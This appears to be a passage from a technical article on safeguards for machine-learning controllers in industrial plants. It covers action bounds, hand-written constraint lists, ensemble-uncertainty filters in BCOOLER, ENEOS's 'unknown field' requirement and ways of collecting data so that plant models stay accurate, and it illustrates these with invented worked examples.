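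The Yokkaichi controller outputs its valve positions directly, and the public accounts of its limits contain no numbers. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, covers the project when operators still decided whether to use each recommendation. It requires the controller's outputs to stay within a range that corresponds to the equipment's safe operating specifications, so that the controller does not cause operating conditions beyond them. Control Global reports that rule-based limits also constrained the controller after it began to act without approval.

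If such a limit replaces a forbidden valve position with the nearest permitted one, the column runs under a slightly different rule from the one the program learned. Engineers tested that rule in the simulator only if they included the same limit in training, and it isn't clear from the accounts whether they did.

The 5% band at Yokkaichi limits the column's liquid level, not the controller's actions. The valves may have to move much further than 5% to keep the level that steady. Whatever the valve limits were, they allowed unfamiliar moves, since plant staff told Yokogawa that the controller sometimes operates the valves in ways people would never think of.

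### Google's narrowed operating regime

Gamble and Gao write that Google deliberately kept its cooling-plant controller within a narrower operating regime, trading potential energy savings for safety and reliability. They planned to widen the boundaries later. Energy savings still averaged around 30%, but they don't estimate what a wider regime would have saved.

By PNNL's estimate of chiller efficiency, lowering the highest permitted water temperature from 45°F to 44°F would make the chillers about 2% less efficient, but only in the hours when 45°F would have used the least energy. In humid weather, the tighter limit would have no effect because the building needs colder water anyway.

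Fixed bounds leave fewer candidates in which the search could find a misleading prediction. If engineers set the bounds around conditions in which the plant has often run, they also exclude the candidates for which the model has the least data.

How much a boundary protects depends on whether it limits actions or predicted conditions. A boundary on actions works even if the model is wrong, but one on predicted temperatures is only a safety margin, which the optimizers in Thind and colleagues' simulations often got past. Gamble and Gao don't explain whether Google narrowed the boundaries on actions, predicted conditions or both.

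### Decisions withheld from the learned model

In BCOOLER, hand-written rules rather than the learned model set the number of running chillers. This number affects energy use. In the data of Luo and colleagues, two chillers used more power than one when the building needed about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed), but less at 800 tons.

To avoid wearing out the chillers, the plant was not to switch them on and off more than once every two hours. A program could therefore switch one off without risking the temperature limit only if the others could handle the load for the next two hours, but BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

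In a hypothetical example, two chillers are running on a warm morning. Each can remove 500 tons, and the load is 480 tons. The network correctly predicts that one chiller will be enough for the next 15 minutes and will use less power, so the search switches the other off. An hour later the load reaches 600 tons and the water starts to warm, but the two-hour constraint that protects the chillers keeps the second one off for another hour, which prolongs the temperature violation.

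Luo and colleagues based the rules on knowledge of what should be a safe number of chillers and on analysis of past data. They said they did this to make learning easier. One can infer fairly directly that the rules also protect against exploitation of model error, because the search doesn't choose the number of chillers and so a wrong prediction can't lead it to choose a bad one. The rules can be wrong too, but no optimizer is searching for the cases where their mistakes look like savings.

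The team also considered letting the program choose the order in which chillers start and stop. The plant can change this order only every few weeks and has to balance the chillers' running time over a similar period, so the program would have had to predict several weeks ahead. The team left this decision out of the live experiment.

### Whether permitted actions keep the plant safe

Keeping every action within its bounds guarantees that the plant is safe only if every permitted combination of actions keeps every measurement within its limits, in all the conditions the plant can encounter. The Japanese summary comes close to saying that bounds are enough when it describes limiting the controller's outputs to prevent unsafe operating conditions.

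A fixed bound does work in the invented plant, which has a 45°F limit on the supply water. Ending the setpoint range at 47.0°F removes both unsafe setpoints and cuts the chance of a violation from 56% to zero. Ending it at 47.5°F leaves one unsafe setpoint and a one-in-three chance of a violation. But to choose the right endpoint, an engineer has to know that the chillers' thermometers read 2°F too high. The bound replaces the controller's model of the plant with the engineer's, which may also be wrong or out of date.

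The real BCOOLER plant had the same 2°F difference and 45°F limit, and BCOOLER correctly inferred that it could use a setpoint of 47°F. But the permitted setpoints went up to 52°F, and those from 48°F to 52°F would have produced water at 46°F to 50°F, above the limit.

Even the 47°F setpoint is safe only while the thermometers read 2°F too high. If a technician recalibrates them overnight, the same setpoint produces 47°F water the next morning. Capping the setpoint at 45°F would prevent this, but while the thermometers still read too high, the water could be no warmer than 43°F, and the plant would lose part of the saving.

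A lower maximum setpoint still doesn't guarantee cold water, because a setpoint is only a target. In US units, the heat that a chiller removes is

tons = flow in gallons per minute × temperature drop in °F ÷ 24

The chilled water can exceed its temperature limit even while the setpoint and the number of chillers stay within BCOOLER's ranges. For example, suppose the thermometers are accurate, the setpoint is 44°F, and one 500-ton chiller is running with a flow of 1,200 gallons per minute. At full power it can cool the water by 10°F, so water that returns from the building at 56°F leaves the chiller at 46°F, already over the limit. A building load of 600 tons then heats the water by 12°F, so it returns at 58°F and leaves at 48°F on the next pass.

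Engineers could add a conditional bound, for example that at least two chillers must run when the load is above 450 tons. BCOOLER's configuration allowed limits that combine actions with sensor readings, so it could express such a rule. But this rule assumes that one chiller can handle 450 tons. If dirt reduces a chiller's capacity to 430 tons, the rule still lets it run alone at loads between 430 and 450 tons, which it can't handle. As engineers add more conditions, the list of bounds increasingly becomes a hand-written model of the plant, with its own errors.

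Action bounds therefore fully guarantee only limits on the actions themselves, such as a pump's minimum flow. They can rule out some of the worst choices for a temperature, but the controller still needs a prediction to stay within the limit. BCOOLER had 24 observation constraints for this purpose, in addition to 59 action constraints.

### Writing the list of limits

The facility managers at the Trane sites had never needed to express their constraints mathematically. Before the live experiments began, the managers, Trane and the developers wrote a long list of constraints specifically for BCOOLER. Luo and colleagues describe this work as time-consuming and error-prone.

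Some limits are hard to write because they depend on conditions. One limit on a temperature *t₁* had this form:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

The other symbols stand for sensor readings and for values that the manager could change. Luo and colleagues don't interpret the formula, but it appears to set a basic limit that falls from *l₁* to *h₁* as *o₁* rises from *l₂* to *h₂*. The formula then adds three degrees and caps the result at *h₃*.

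Suppose *o₁* is the outdoor temperature, the basic limit falls from 50°F on a 50°F day to 44°F on an 80°F day, and the absolute maximum is 52°F. The highest permitted water temperature is then 50°F on a 65°F day and 47°F on a 90°F day. An operator might describe this as keeping the water colder when it is hot outside.

The developers found that some sensors used different units from the constants in the constraints, a small mistake that can make a correct limit useless. Suppose the maximum pressure is listed as 138, meaning kilopascals, but the sensor reports in psi. A reading of 25 would pass, although 25 psi is about 172 kilopascals.

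Limits that are each reasonable can also conflict. In some cycles BCOOLER produced no action because the constraints had eliminated every candidate, and the conventional controller took over. Luo and colleagues don't say which limits conflicted, but an invented example shows how this can happen. One rule requires at least 1,000 gallons per minute for each running pump, another allows at most 1,800 for each running chiller, and a third requires two running pumps. With two chillers, any flow between 2,000 and 3,600 is acceptable, but with one, the flow would have to be at least 2,000 and at most 1,800, which is impossible. A review done in summer, when two chillers are always running, would not reveal the conflict.

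Other limits left some actions available but were tighter than necessary. The developers regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of Trane's rule-based controller. Several times they found that the rule-based controller had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed it. They then worked with Trane to relax those constraints. Some limits on measurements were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team corrected these too. Relaxing a constraint is easier to justify when the rule-based controller has already taken the action, because the plant has a record of what followed. A different load or different settings elsewhere could still change the result.

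Both checks find limits that are too strict. If the limits permit no action, the search visibly stops, and if they forbid an action that the old controller uses, the comparison shows it. A missing limit is harder to notice, particularly if the old controller never came near it, because its operation then never showed that the plant needed one. The optimizer finds an action that uses less energy, and the change looks like an improvement in the log until someone at the plant notices its other effects.

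## Rejecting actions whose outcome the model is unsure of

Bounding a controller's actions can't guarantee that the temperature stays within its limit, so the controller still has to predict the temperature, and some predictions are more reliable than others. Google's cooling-plant controller and BCOOLER both estimated how uncertain each prediction was and avoided actions whose outcomes were too uncertain.

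### Google's confidence filter

Gamble and Gao list the filter among eight safety mechanisms. For every potential action, the program calculates its confidence that the action is a good one, and it eliminates actions with low confidence. Gamble and Gao don't explain how the program calculates confidence or where the cut-off lies. They also don't make clear whether a "good" action saves energy, stays within the limits, or does both.

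BCOOLER is the best available guide to Google's filter, since its core algorithm is similar. It measures confidence by how much several neural networks disagree, but it doesn't drop every low-confidence action. Suppose the networks predict supply water at 40°F, give or take 3°F, and the upper limit is 45°F. Google's filter, as Gamble and Gao describe it, might drop the action because the prediction is so uncertain. BCOOLER would keep it, because even 43°F is within the limit. Either the two filters differ or the announcement simplified Google's.

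### BCOOLER's selection rule

BCOOLER's ten networks form an *ensemble*, a set of models trained on the same task. They learn from the same examples, but each starts with different random weights and receives the examples in a different order. For every candidate action *a*, each network predicts energy use and every measurement that has a limit. The program then computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each set of ten predictions, where σ is roughly how far a typical prediction lies from the mean.

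A candidate survives the filter only if, for every measurement *c* with an upper limit *u*,

μ_c(a) + α σ_c(a) ≤ u

The constant α sets the size of the safety margin. Luo and colleagues used α = 1, so the mean prediction must be at least one standard deviation below the limit. For a lower limit the margin presumably goes the other way. Among the survivors, the program normally picks the action with the lowest value of

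μ_E(a) + α σ_E(a)

where *E* is energy use. An action with uncertain savings therefore has to promise larger ones. The program applies both rules to all of its roughly 100,000 candidates, using predictions for the next 15 minutes.

The developers considered two alternatives before choosing this design. The first, guaranteeing that no future measurement would break its limit, was impossible. The second, penalizing violations so that the program could weigh them against energy use, would have required someone to decide how many kilowatts a degree above the limit was worth, and the developers found such values very hard to obtain. Because small violations were tolerable, they settled for a filter that applies the limits strictly to predictions but does not guarantee that the plant will stay within them.

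In 5% of cycles, or about 14 times in a full day of control, the program explores. It applies the same constraint filter but ranks the remaining actions by μ_E − α σ_E, so uncertainty about energy use counts in an action's favor. It does this to try actions that might save a lot of energy, so that the next day's training data show whether they do.

An exploration step doesn't always take the top-ranked action. It draws one at random, with probability

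P(a) ∝ exp(−β (μ_E(a) − α σ_E(a)))

Luo and colleagues set β to 0.01 but don't state the units of the energy score. If the score is in kilowatts, an action that looks 10 kW better is only about 11% more likely to be drawn, so exploration is nearly random among the actions that weren't rejected. But they call β a temperature, which usually divides the score instead of multiplying it. If β divides the score, the program would nearly always draw the top-ranked action.

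Luo and colleagues cite papers that use an ensemble's disagreement as a penalty and others that use it as an exploration bonus, but they found no earlier algorithm that did both in the same way.

### A worked example at a 45°F limit

In this example with invented numbers, two chillers each supply half of a building's water, which must not exceed 45°F. In all of the training data, both chillers' thermometers read 2°F too high. A technician then recalibrates one thermometer. At the same setpoint, that chiller now delivers water 2°F warmer than before, so the mixed supply is 1°F warmer than the networks predict.

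The program considers four candidate actions. The temperatures are the highest in the next 15 minutes.

| Candidate | Mean prediction | Standard deviation | Mean + one standard deviation | Filter | Actual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.7°F | 0.2°F | 43.9°F | accepts | 44.7°F |
| B | 44.2°F | 1.1°F | 45.3°F | rejects | 44.9°F |
| C | 44.6°F | 0.2°F | 44.8°F | accepts | 45.6°F |
| D | 43.0°F | 0.3°F | 43.3°F | accepts | 44.0°F |

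Candidate B combines a pump flow and a tower setting that rarely occur together in the log. The ten networks predict 42.6, 42.9, 43.2, 43.6, 44.0, 44.4, 44.8, 45.1, 45.5 and 45.9°F. Their mean is within the limit and B would in fact have been safe, but the filter rejects it because the predictions are so far apart.

Candidate C uses familiar settings, and its ten predictions all lie between 44.3 and 44.9°F. The filter accepts it, although the supply water would reach 45.6°F. The networks make similar predictions because they were all trained on data recorded before the recalibration.

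The program then compares the predicted power of the three survivors:

| Candidate | Mean prediction | Standard deviation | Normal score (mean + σ) | Exploration score (mean − σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 kW | 4 kW | 304 | 296 |
| C | 286 kW | 5 kW | 291 | 281 |
| D | 295 kW | 25 kW | 320 | 270 |

In a normal cycle, the program picks C and breaks the limit. In an exploration cycle, D moves from last place to first because its energy use is so uncertain. With β = 0.01 and scores in kilowatts, the program would draw D 37% of the time, C 34% and A 29%.

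The mean prediction for C is 1°F too low, which is five times its standard deviation, so a margin that covered this error would need α = 5. An action as uncertain as B would then pass only if its mean prediction were 39.5°F or lower. The program would reject most unfamiliar actions to protect against an error unrelated to unfamiliarity.

### Does disagreement show where data are thin?

The argument for the filter is that the networks disagree where data are sparse, the model's error is large where they disagree, and one standard deviation is a large enough margin.

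Luo and colleagues expect ensemble uncertainty to be lower for combinations of conditions and actions that are common in the data than for rare ones. For example, ten flexible curves fitted to the same points nearly coincide at those points but can spread apart in the gaps, where each curve's shape depends more on how its training started.

The filter fails if all ten networks learn to ignore the unfamiliar input. BCOOLER's early networks often ignored the actions. An ensemble of such networks has the same standard deviation for every candidate action, so the filter can't distinguish familiar settings from ones the plant has never used. Luo and colleagues discovered the problem by testing how the predictions responded to changed actions, and they don't report any warning from the ensemble.

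The choice of inputs can also hide unfamiliar conditions. BCOOLER's ten networks received fewer than a third of the available measurements. If something unusual at the plant affects only the measurements they don't receive, their inputs stay ordinary and their disagreement doesn't rise.

Developers can make the networks less alike by training each on a different random sample of the log. This would show how much a prediction depends on particular examples, but no sample would include a condition missing from the log.

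Dependence between ensemble members is a known problem in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data. Luo and colleagues cite *Why so pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) on this problem. In many offline methods, a network learns partly from the ensemble's estimates of future value, so an error can spread from one member to the others. BCOOLER avoids this because its networks learn from measured energy use and temperatures, though they can still share an error that comes from the measurements.

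### Does disagreement show where the model is wrong?

If error is always large where the networks disagree, that shows only that the filter rejects some bad actions. To trust the actions it accepts, engineers also need error to be small where the networks agree, which is not the case for candidate C.

Sensor recalibration is a realistic cause, and daily retraining corrects the resulting error slowly. Each day adds about 300 examples. If the training set covers a month, only about 3% of it reflects the new calibration after one day. The networks might adapt faster if their inputs let them compare the chillers' thermometers with the sensor on the common pipe, and if the log contains earlier jumps to learn from.

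A software update that makes the pumps deliver less water for the same command can have the same effect. The old data strongly support the wrong prediction, so all ten networks make it with little disagreement.

The opposite mistake is to reject a safe action because the networks disagree. This wastes energy, and the mistake can persist. The exploration rule rewards uncertainty about energy use, but the filter still rejects actions with too much uncertainty about a limit. The plant then never tries them, so the log gains no direct evidence that they are safe. The permitted region can still grow as the program tries allowed actions near its edge and the new data reduce disagreement about actions just beyond it.

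This also means that exploration depends on the temperature predictions where they may be least accurate. An action with very uncertain energy use probably has few similar examples in the log. The filter protects the plant during such a step only if the networks' temperature predictions also disagree. BCOOLER's energy and temperature predictions can use different inputs, so one can be uncertain while the other is not.

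### Is one standard deviation enough?

The standard deviation measures only how the ten networks differ from one another. An error that they all share leaves it unchanged.

Suppose each network's error has two parts, one independent across networks and one common to all ten, and both are normally distributed around zero. The table gives the chance that the filter accepts a single action, chosen without any search, that would put the water just over the limit.

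| Typical size of the shared error | No margin (α = 0) | One standard deviation (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.6% |
| Equal to a network's own error | 50% | 18% |
| Twice a network's own error | 50% | 32% |

The margin works very well when the errors are independent, because the average of ten predictions is then much more accurate than a single one. One standard deviation of the individual predictions is therefore a generous allowance for the error of the average. As the shared error grows, averaging removes less of the total error, and the margin covers a smaller share of what remains. Luo and colleagues don't publish an estimate of the shared error, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the real plants.

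The plant also needs a margin for ordinary disturbances, which disagreement between the networks doesn't measure. BCOOLER's developers trained the networks to minimize squared error, which teaches a network to predict the average outcome. Suppose that under certain conditions the highest temperature is 44.5°F half of the time and 45.5°F the other half, depending on whether the sun comes out. Ten perfectly trained networks would all predict 45.0°F, so the standard deviation of their predictions would be zero. The filter would accept the action, and the plant would exceed its limit half of the time.

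The model is right about the average, so this is not constraint exploitation, but it affects how engineers should choose the margin. As data accumulate and the networks converge, the margin shrinks towards zero, while the weather stays just as variable. A separate allowance for disturbances, based on how widely past readings scattered around the predictions, would not disappear.

Luo and colleagues don't explain why they chose α = 1, and they made further manual adjustments where the filter was not enough. They tested BCOOLER only as a whole, because a fair comparison of individual techniques would have required running two versions of the controller for long enough in similar conditions. The trials therefore give no separate estimate of how much the uncertainty margin helped.

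A useful check would be to count how often the highest reading exceeded μ + σ after the actions BCOOLER took, rather than after randomly chosen ones.

### Selection among many candidates

The 0.6% in the table applies to one candidate. If the search includes 100 such candidates, each just over the limit and with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 44%, and with 500 it is about 94%. A candidate that passes by mistake is chosen only if it scores better than the others that passed, but it has a good chance of that because warmer water often saves energy.

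This is less alarming because the chance of passing falls quickly for candidates further over the limit, so independent errors mostly let through small violations. Many of BCOOLER's candidates are also near-copies of one another, so their errors are correlated.

The filter also changes which mistakes the search can exploit. Without a margin, the search can exploit any temperature prediction that is too low, and these are most common where the networks' predictions are erratic. The margin counts a large standard deviation against an action even if its mean is low. The search can then exploit only actions for which the mean and standard deviation are both too small, meaning that the networks agree on a temperature that is too low. A standard deviation calculated from only ten predictions varies considerably by chance, and the search favors candidates for which it comes out low.

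A larger α chosen from ordinary test data might protect less than the test suggests. In Thind and colleagues' simulations, a margin sized on random points often failed at the points the optimizer chose, although that margin was not based on ensemble disagreement.

### The "unknown field" signal at ENEOS

A controller can also warn operators when the plant has moved outside the controller's training conditions. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes describes such a requirement for a controller that the oil refiner ENEOS Corporation was developing with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. This project is separate from the Yokkaichi column, although the company names are similar and both projects involve butadiene.

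The ENEOS controller was to learn from past process data how the plant's flows and product properties would develop, and to send its settings directly to the plant. It had to indicate whether the current operating zone was inside its trained range, and to output "this is an unknown field" when it was not. The developers also had to limit how often the controller judged the plant to be inside the trained range when it was outside. If the plant spent 100 hours a year outside the range, a 5% error rate would mean the controller misjudged five of those hours.

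The Liaison Council doesn't give the permitted rate, a method for recognizing unfamiliar conditions, or the action that should follow the warning. It also gives no limit on false warnings, so a program that always output "unknown" would meet the requirement, though operators would soon learn to ignore it.

BCOOLER's published algorithm has no equivalent signal. Its uncertainty margin affects its decisions only when a prediction is fairly close to a limit, so it can keep control in completely unfamiliar weather as long as the predicted water is cold enough. If the networks' predictions differ so much that the filter rejects every candidate action, BCOOLER returns control to the rule-based controller, in effect treating the situation as unknown.

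However, a warning about the plant's current operating zone might miss an unusual action in ordinary conditions. In the worked example, the plant is in a familiar state when the program evaluates candidate B. BCOOLER's filter rejects B and leaves the other actions available, but a warning based only on the plant's state can't distinguish between them. Neither method would reliably catch candidate C, because both the state and the action are familiar.

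### What ENEOS put into operation

ENEOS (2021) announced that the project's program had run a butadiene extraction unit automatically and continuously for two days, monitoring 25 important variables and adjusting 12 valves. The program had learned from past operating data and simulator data.

The program began running the butadiene unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery continuously in January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). By then it used 363 sensors for its predictions. In the tests after the two-day trial, it had monitored 13 key variables and adjusted nine valves, fewer than in 2021, and the companies don't explain the reduction. ENEOS (2024) described the program as in constant use on the unit in a progress report to a government and industry council.

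A larger installation followed in January 2024 on the refinery's atmospheric distillation unit, which separates crude oil into fractions. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation of Crude Oil* (2024) reports that the program monitors 24 key variables, uses data from 930 sensors and adjusts 13 valves. It also has to keep the unit steady during switches between crude oils, when a warning about unfamiliar conditions would be particularly useful. An undated ENEOS page, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists both units as in regular operation.

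The "unknown field" signal does not appear in any of these accounts. The companies may have built it and left it out of short announcements, or replaced it with something else. The requirement is good evidence that the developers considered the problem in 2021, but it doesn't establish that the working controllers have such a signal.

In a presentation on its plans, ENEOS (2020) also expected to detect equipment trouble early by comparing the program's predictions with sensor measurements. The same comparison can reveal an error that all members of an ensemble share. In the worked example, the water would come out 1°F warmer than the mean prediction every cycle, however closely the networks agreed. Such a consistent gap would indicate that the plant or its sensors had changed. But the comparison needs a measurement, so it can detect the error only after the controller has acted on the wrong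 prediction.

### The Yokkaichi column

No public account of the Yokkaichi controller describes a filter for uncertain actions or a signal for unfamiliar conditions. The Liaison Council document that covers both this project and the ENEOS one requires the Yokkaichi controller to have a restricted output range and a certain accuracy, but not an "unknown field" output. At that stage the controller only made recommendations, and operators could reject any that looked wrong. Control Global lists the safeguards that applied once the controller acted directly: rule-based limits, the existing alarms and interlocks, and the operators' ability to switch it off.

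BCOOLER's filter would need changes to work with this controller, because the learned policy makes no forecast to compare with a limit. Engineers could instead train ten policies and reject a valve position on which the policies disagreed. They could also use the similarity scores from the algorithm's kernel to detect readings unlike those in training. Both methods could flag conditions that the training runs never covered, but neither would reliably detect a fault in the simulator. Ten policies trained in the same faulty simulator can all learn the same mistake, and the column's readings can closely resemble the simulated ones even when the column responds differently to the valves.

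## Making the model accurate where the controller operates

Fixed bounds and uncertainty filters keep the optimizer out of regions where its model may be wrong. They don't improve the model in those regions, and the plant loses any savings from operating there. The alternative is to correct the model, using measurements from those regions or a more accurate simulator.

In the invented 45°F example, correcting the prediction would lead the optimizer to the cheapest safe setpoint without a cap. If a technician later recalibrated the thermometers, new data could correct the model again, while a cap would stay wrong until someone changed it. But each correction changes which actions the model predicts will be cheapest, so developers need data from the conditions where the controller operates next.

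### Three models of one server floor

Lazic and colleagues compared three ways of collecting data for their linear model. They let each resulting controller run the server floor for about a day.

- Model 1 learned from three hours of random fan and valve movements, within the fixed range and step limit.
- Model 2 learned from a week of logs from the floor's conventional PID controllers.
- Model 3 learned from three hours of data from a controller that optimized without exploring. At each step this controller treated the model fitted so far as correct and took the best action under it, within a safe range.

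The costs below are unitless and combine fan power and water use. They cover only the times and air-handling units for which the temperature was within 0.25°C of its target and the pressure was similarly close. "Cooler water" enters at 20.5°C or below, and "low load" means the servers are at 70% of their maximum power or less.

| | Model 1 (random exploration) | Model 2 (conventional logs) | Model 3 (no exploration) |
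|---|---|---|---|
| Share of data close to both targets | 85.8% | 77.2% | 87.9% |
| Cost, cooler water and low load | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Cost, warmer water and low load | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Cost, cooler water and high load | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
| Cost, warmer water and high load | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| Cost, all conditions | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

All three controllers kept the floor near its targets most of the time, but Model 2's had the largest steady-state error, meaning its readings settled furthest from the targets. Model 3's controller held the targets slightly more often than Model 1's but at a much higher cost. The incoming water was warmer on the day Model 3's controller ran, but this explains little of the difference. Weighting all three controllers by the mix of conditions Model 1's controller faced gives average costs of 110, 118 and 137.

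Each controller ran for only one day, so differences between the days could explain part of the 7% gap between Models 1 and 2. Chance is less likely to explain the gap of about 24% between Models 1 and 3, which appears in all four conditions. Lazic and colleagues measured cost and distance from targets, but they don't report how often each controller exceeded an upper temperature limit.

### Why 56 times more data was less informative

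At one reading every 30 seconds, three hours give 360 time steps and a week gives 20,160. The week's data were less useful because the PID controllers had kept the floor in a narrow range of conditions.

These controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. If that offset was 2°C and the water warmed from 20.0°C to 20.5°C, the loop adjusted the valve until the air was at 22.5°C. The rule "air equals water plus two" would fit the whole week almost perfectly without including the valve position. A model that learned only this rule would predict that closing the valve has no effect on the air temperature, and an optimizer would close it to save water.

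Lazic and colleagues suggest this is a likely weakness of Model 2. They add that a model trained on readings that hardly vary may predict no change. Model 2 must have captured some of the effects of the fans and valves, since its controller still held the targets most of the time.

A little algebra shows why more data of the same kind doesn't help. Let *x* be the number of degrees above the target and *u* the extra cooling, and suppose that

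x[t+1] = a x[t] − b u[t]

where *b* is the effect of the cooling. If the old controller always sets u = kx, the log contains only

x[t+1] = (a − bk) x[t]

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the excess in the log shrinks to 60% of its size at each step. Then a = 0.9 with b = 0.6 and a = 0.7 with b = 0.2 both fit perfectly, although the cooling is three times as effective in the first case. A longer log gives a more precise estimate of the 60% but can't determine *a* and *b* separately.

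Random exploration adds a movement *v* that doesn't depend on the temperature, so u = kx + v. The next reading then changes by −bv, which makes the effect of the cooling visible in the data. Moving every fan and valve independently also separates the effects of neighboring units.

Model 3's data covered a wider range of actions than Model 2's, but the controller chose all of them to suit its current model. Lazic and colleagues note that this approach, known as *certainty equivalence*, can get stuck on a wrong model. The algebra overstates the problem for Model 3, because its controller changed its rule whenever the model changed, which provided some variation.

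### Updating the model during control

Model 1's training continued after the exploration ended. But a well-controlled floor mostly produces steady readings, and training on all of them would gradually make the data resemble the PID logs. Lazic and colleagues therefore updated the model selectively. For each measured variable *s*, they estimated the normal error σₛ from the training data, and they used a new example only if

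|reading − prediction| > 2σₛ

If σₛ is 0.1°C, the program ignores an error of 0.15°C and learns from one of 0.25°C. With normally distributed errors, about 5% of steps would pass this test by chance, or roughly 130 a day for each variable.

The rule can correct the model within one 30-second step of a large error, but by then the controller has already acted on the wrong prediction. A broken sensor also produces large errors, so the rule can select readings that should not enter the model. Lazic and colleagues used the median of each local group of sensors, which reduces this danger. They also mention that rare conditions and gradual drift might require new exploration during long operation, but they did not study this.

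### Networks that ignored the actions

Like Model 2, BCOOLER's early networks ignored the actions because the logged settings hardly varied. An average prediction error can hide this fault almost completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling-tower setpoint is 75°F in 98% of the log and 70°F in the rest, and that the lower setting saves 20 kW. Because of noise, even a perfect network has a typical error of 15 kW, while one that ignores the setpoint has a typical error of 15.3 kW. Nobody would reject a network over that difference, but this one has missed the entire saving that the optimizer is supposed to find. Testing on a held-out part of the same log would give the same result, since the setpoint rarely changes there either.

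Luo and colleagues therefore tested how the model's predictions responded to each action. They first used expert knowledge and historical data to list a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce. For example, experts knew that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy, and the developers measured this effect by comparing records with similar weather and load.

Each test changed a single action in one real record and left everything else alone. One test moved a chiller setpoint of 42°F up and down by half a degree. By PNNL's estimate of 2% per degree, raising the setpoint by half a degree should reduce a 300 kW chiller's power by about 3 kW, but a network that ignored the setpoint would predict no change.

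The developers combined the tests into one score:

score = average over relationships of (average |predicted change − expected change| ÷ typical size)

The typical size was usually the standard deviation of the expected trend, so that relationships in different units counted about equally. They chose a constant by hand for energy use, because most of its variation came from the weather. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

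The tests cover only a few dozen of the 300 possible pairs of BCOOLER's 12 actions and 25 predictions. They also change one action at a time, so they miss errors that appear only when actions are combined, and the optimizer searches through combinations. An average score can be good even when one important response is wrong.

A network can pass every test and still predict the wrong temperature. After a thermometer recalibration, the network still correctly predicts that raising the setpoint by 1°F warms the water by 1°F, but the temperature it predicts is wrong by the size of the recalibration.

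### Choosing the inputs and the training data

The developers removed most of the other inputs so that the networks would use the actions. For each group of predictions, they started with the actions that directly affect it and added a handful of important measurements. Predicting water flow, for example, might need only the flow setpoint and some readings from near the pump, while predicting energy use needs almost every action.

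Removing inputs works because a network can often predict well from a substitute for the action. If the flow setpoint hardly ever changes, the latest flow reading predicts the next one as well as the setpoint does. Without that reading, the network has to use the setpoint.

This sometimes raised the average prediction error, which the developers accepted in return for better responses to the actions. The networks with separate inputs for each group matched the expected responses much better than the original design did. More complicated inputs that combined measurements brought little further improvement.

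Removing the wrong measurement from the model's inputs can create a different error. For example, if the old rules always started a second pump when the building needed more cooling, a network that no longer receives the cooling load may attribute all the extra power use to the pump. The response tests can reveal this error if the developers know roughly how much power a pump should use.

Even with better inputs, the networks didn't learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affects energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. One solution was to discard the data from Trane's controller and train only on BCOOLER's, even though Trane's controller had produced about ten times as much. Luo and colleagues suspected that the Trane controller's fixed rules had tied the number of pumps too closely to other conditions for the networks to separate their effects.

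Luo and colleagues call the remaining data BCOOLER's "exploration data". This probably means everything recorded while BCOOLER was in control, not just the 5% of cycles in which it deliberately explored. BCOOLER ran the plant on alternate days during the trials, so a month contained only about 200 exploration cycles, very little for training neural networks. They also write that they retrained the networks every day on all data collected so far. These descriptions are consistent if "all data" means all of BCOOLER's data, but the developers may instead have changed their practice during the project.

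This method can't supply data for BCOOLER's first days on a plant. Its first networks presumably learned from the old controller's log, so they were least reliable when the controller was new. Discarding that log later also removes the data on any weather and loads that occurred only under the old controller.

Daily retraining then lets the networks learn from the optimizer's mistakes. If a misleading prediction leads BCOOLER to choose a setpoint that makes the water too warm, the next day's training set includes the true temperature. The networks do not change until then, so BCOOLER can repeat the mistake every five minutes in similar conditions. The server-floor model, by contrast, could learn from a large error at the next step.

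Retraining helps only if the data are correct. The developers found sensors that were stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. If a thermometer were stuck, for example, the networks would learn that no action affects the water temperature. The developers recalculated some of the bad values from other measurements and dropped the rest. They turned what they learned at the first site into a checklist, which made the work at the second much quicker.

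BCOOLER's energy savings grew during the trial, but this is weak evidence that the new data improved the networks, because Luo and colleagues list software fixes and cooler autumn weather as other possible reasons.

### Checking the Yokkaichi simulator and policy

The developers at Yokkaichi built their simulator from design information and plant data. They published no measure of how closely it matched the real column, but they checked the policy trained in it against real data. The 2021 summary by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes lists simulator data for training and the past year's data from the actual equipment for testing. Yokogawa says that before the 35-day trial, the team used past data to check whether the control was stable and what the controller did when problems occurred. It also used live data to check whether the product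 met its specifications and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. According to Control Global, the team went back to training if the controller's behavior was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

Past data can only partly test a policy. Suppose the log shows that an operator set the waste-heat valve to 40% as the level rose, but the policy chooses 55% given the same readings. The log contains the column's response to 40% but not to 55%, so engineers have to judge the policy's choice from experience or run it in the simulator, which may have the fault they are looking for. The check is most informative when the policy agrees with the operators, but a policy that always agreed with them would save no steam. The controller later used about 40% less steam than manual control, so it must have differed from the operators often or by a lot.

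Engineers could test the simulator more directly with the same log, by feeding in the operators' recorded valve positions and comparing the simulated level with the recorded one. None of the public accounts mentions such a comparison, though adjusting a simulator to plant data usually involves one. The comparison would still cover only the valve movements that operators had made.

Live data provide better evidence when operators apply the controller's recommendations, as they did during the review period before closed-loop control. The column then responds to the controller's own choices, but only to those the operators accepted.

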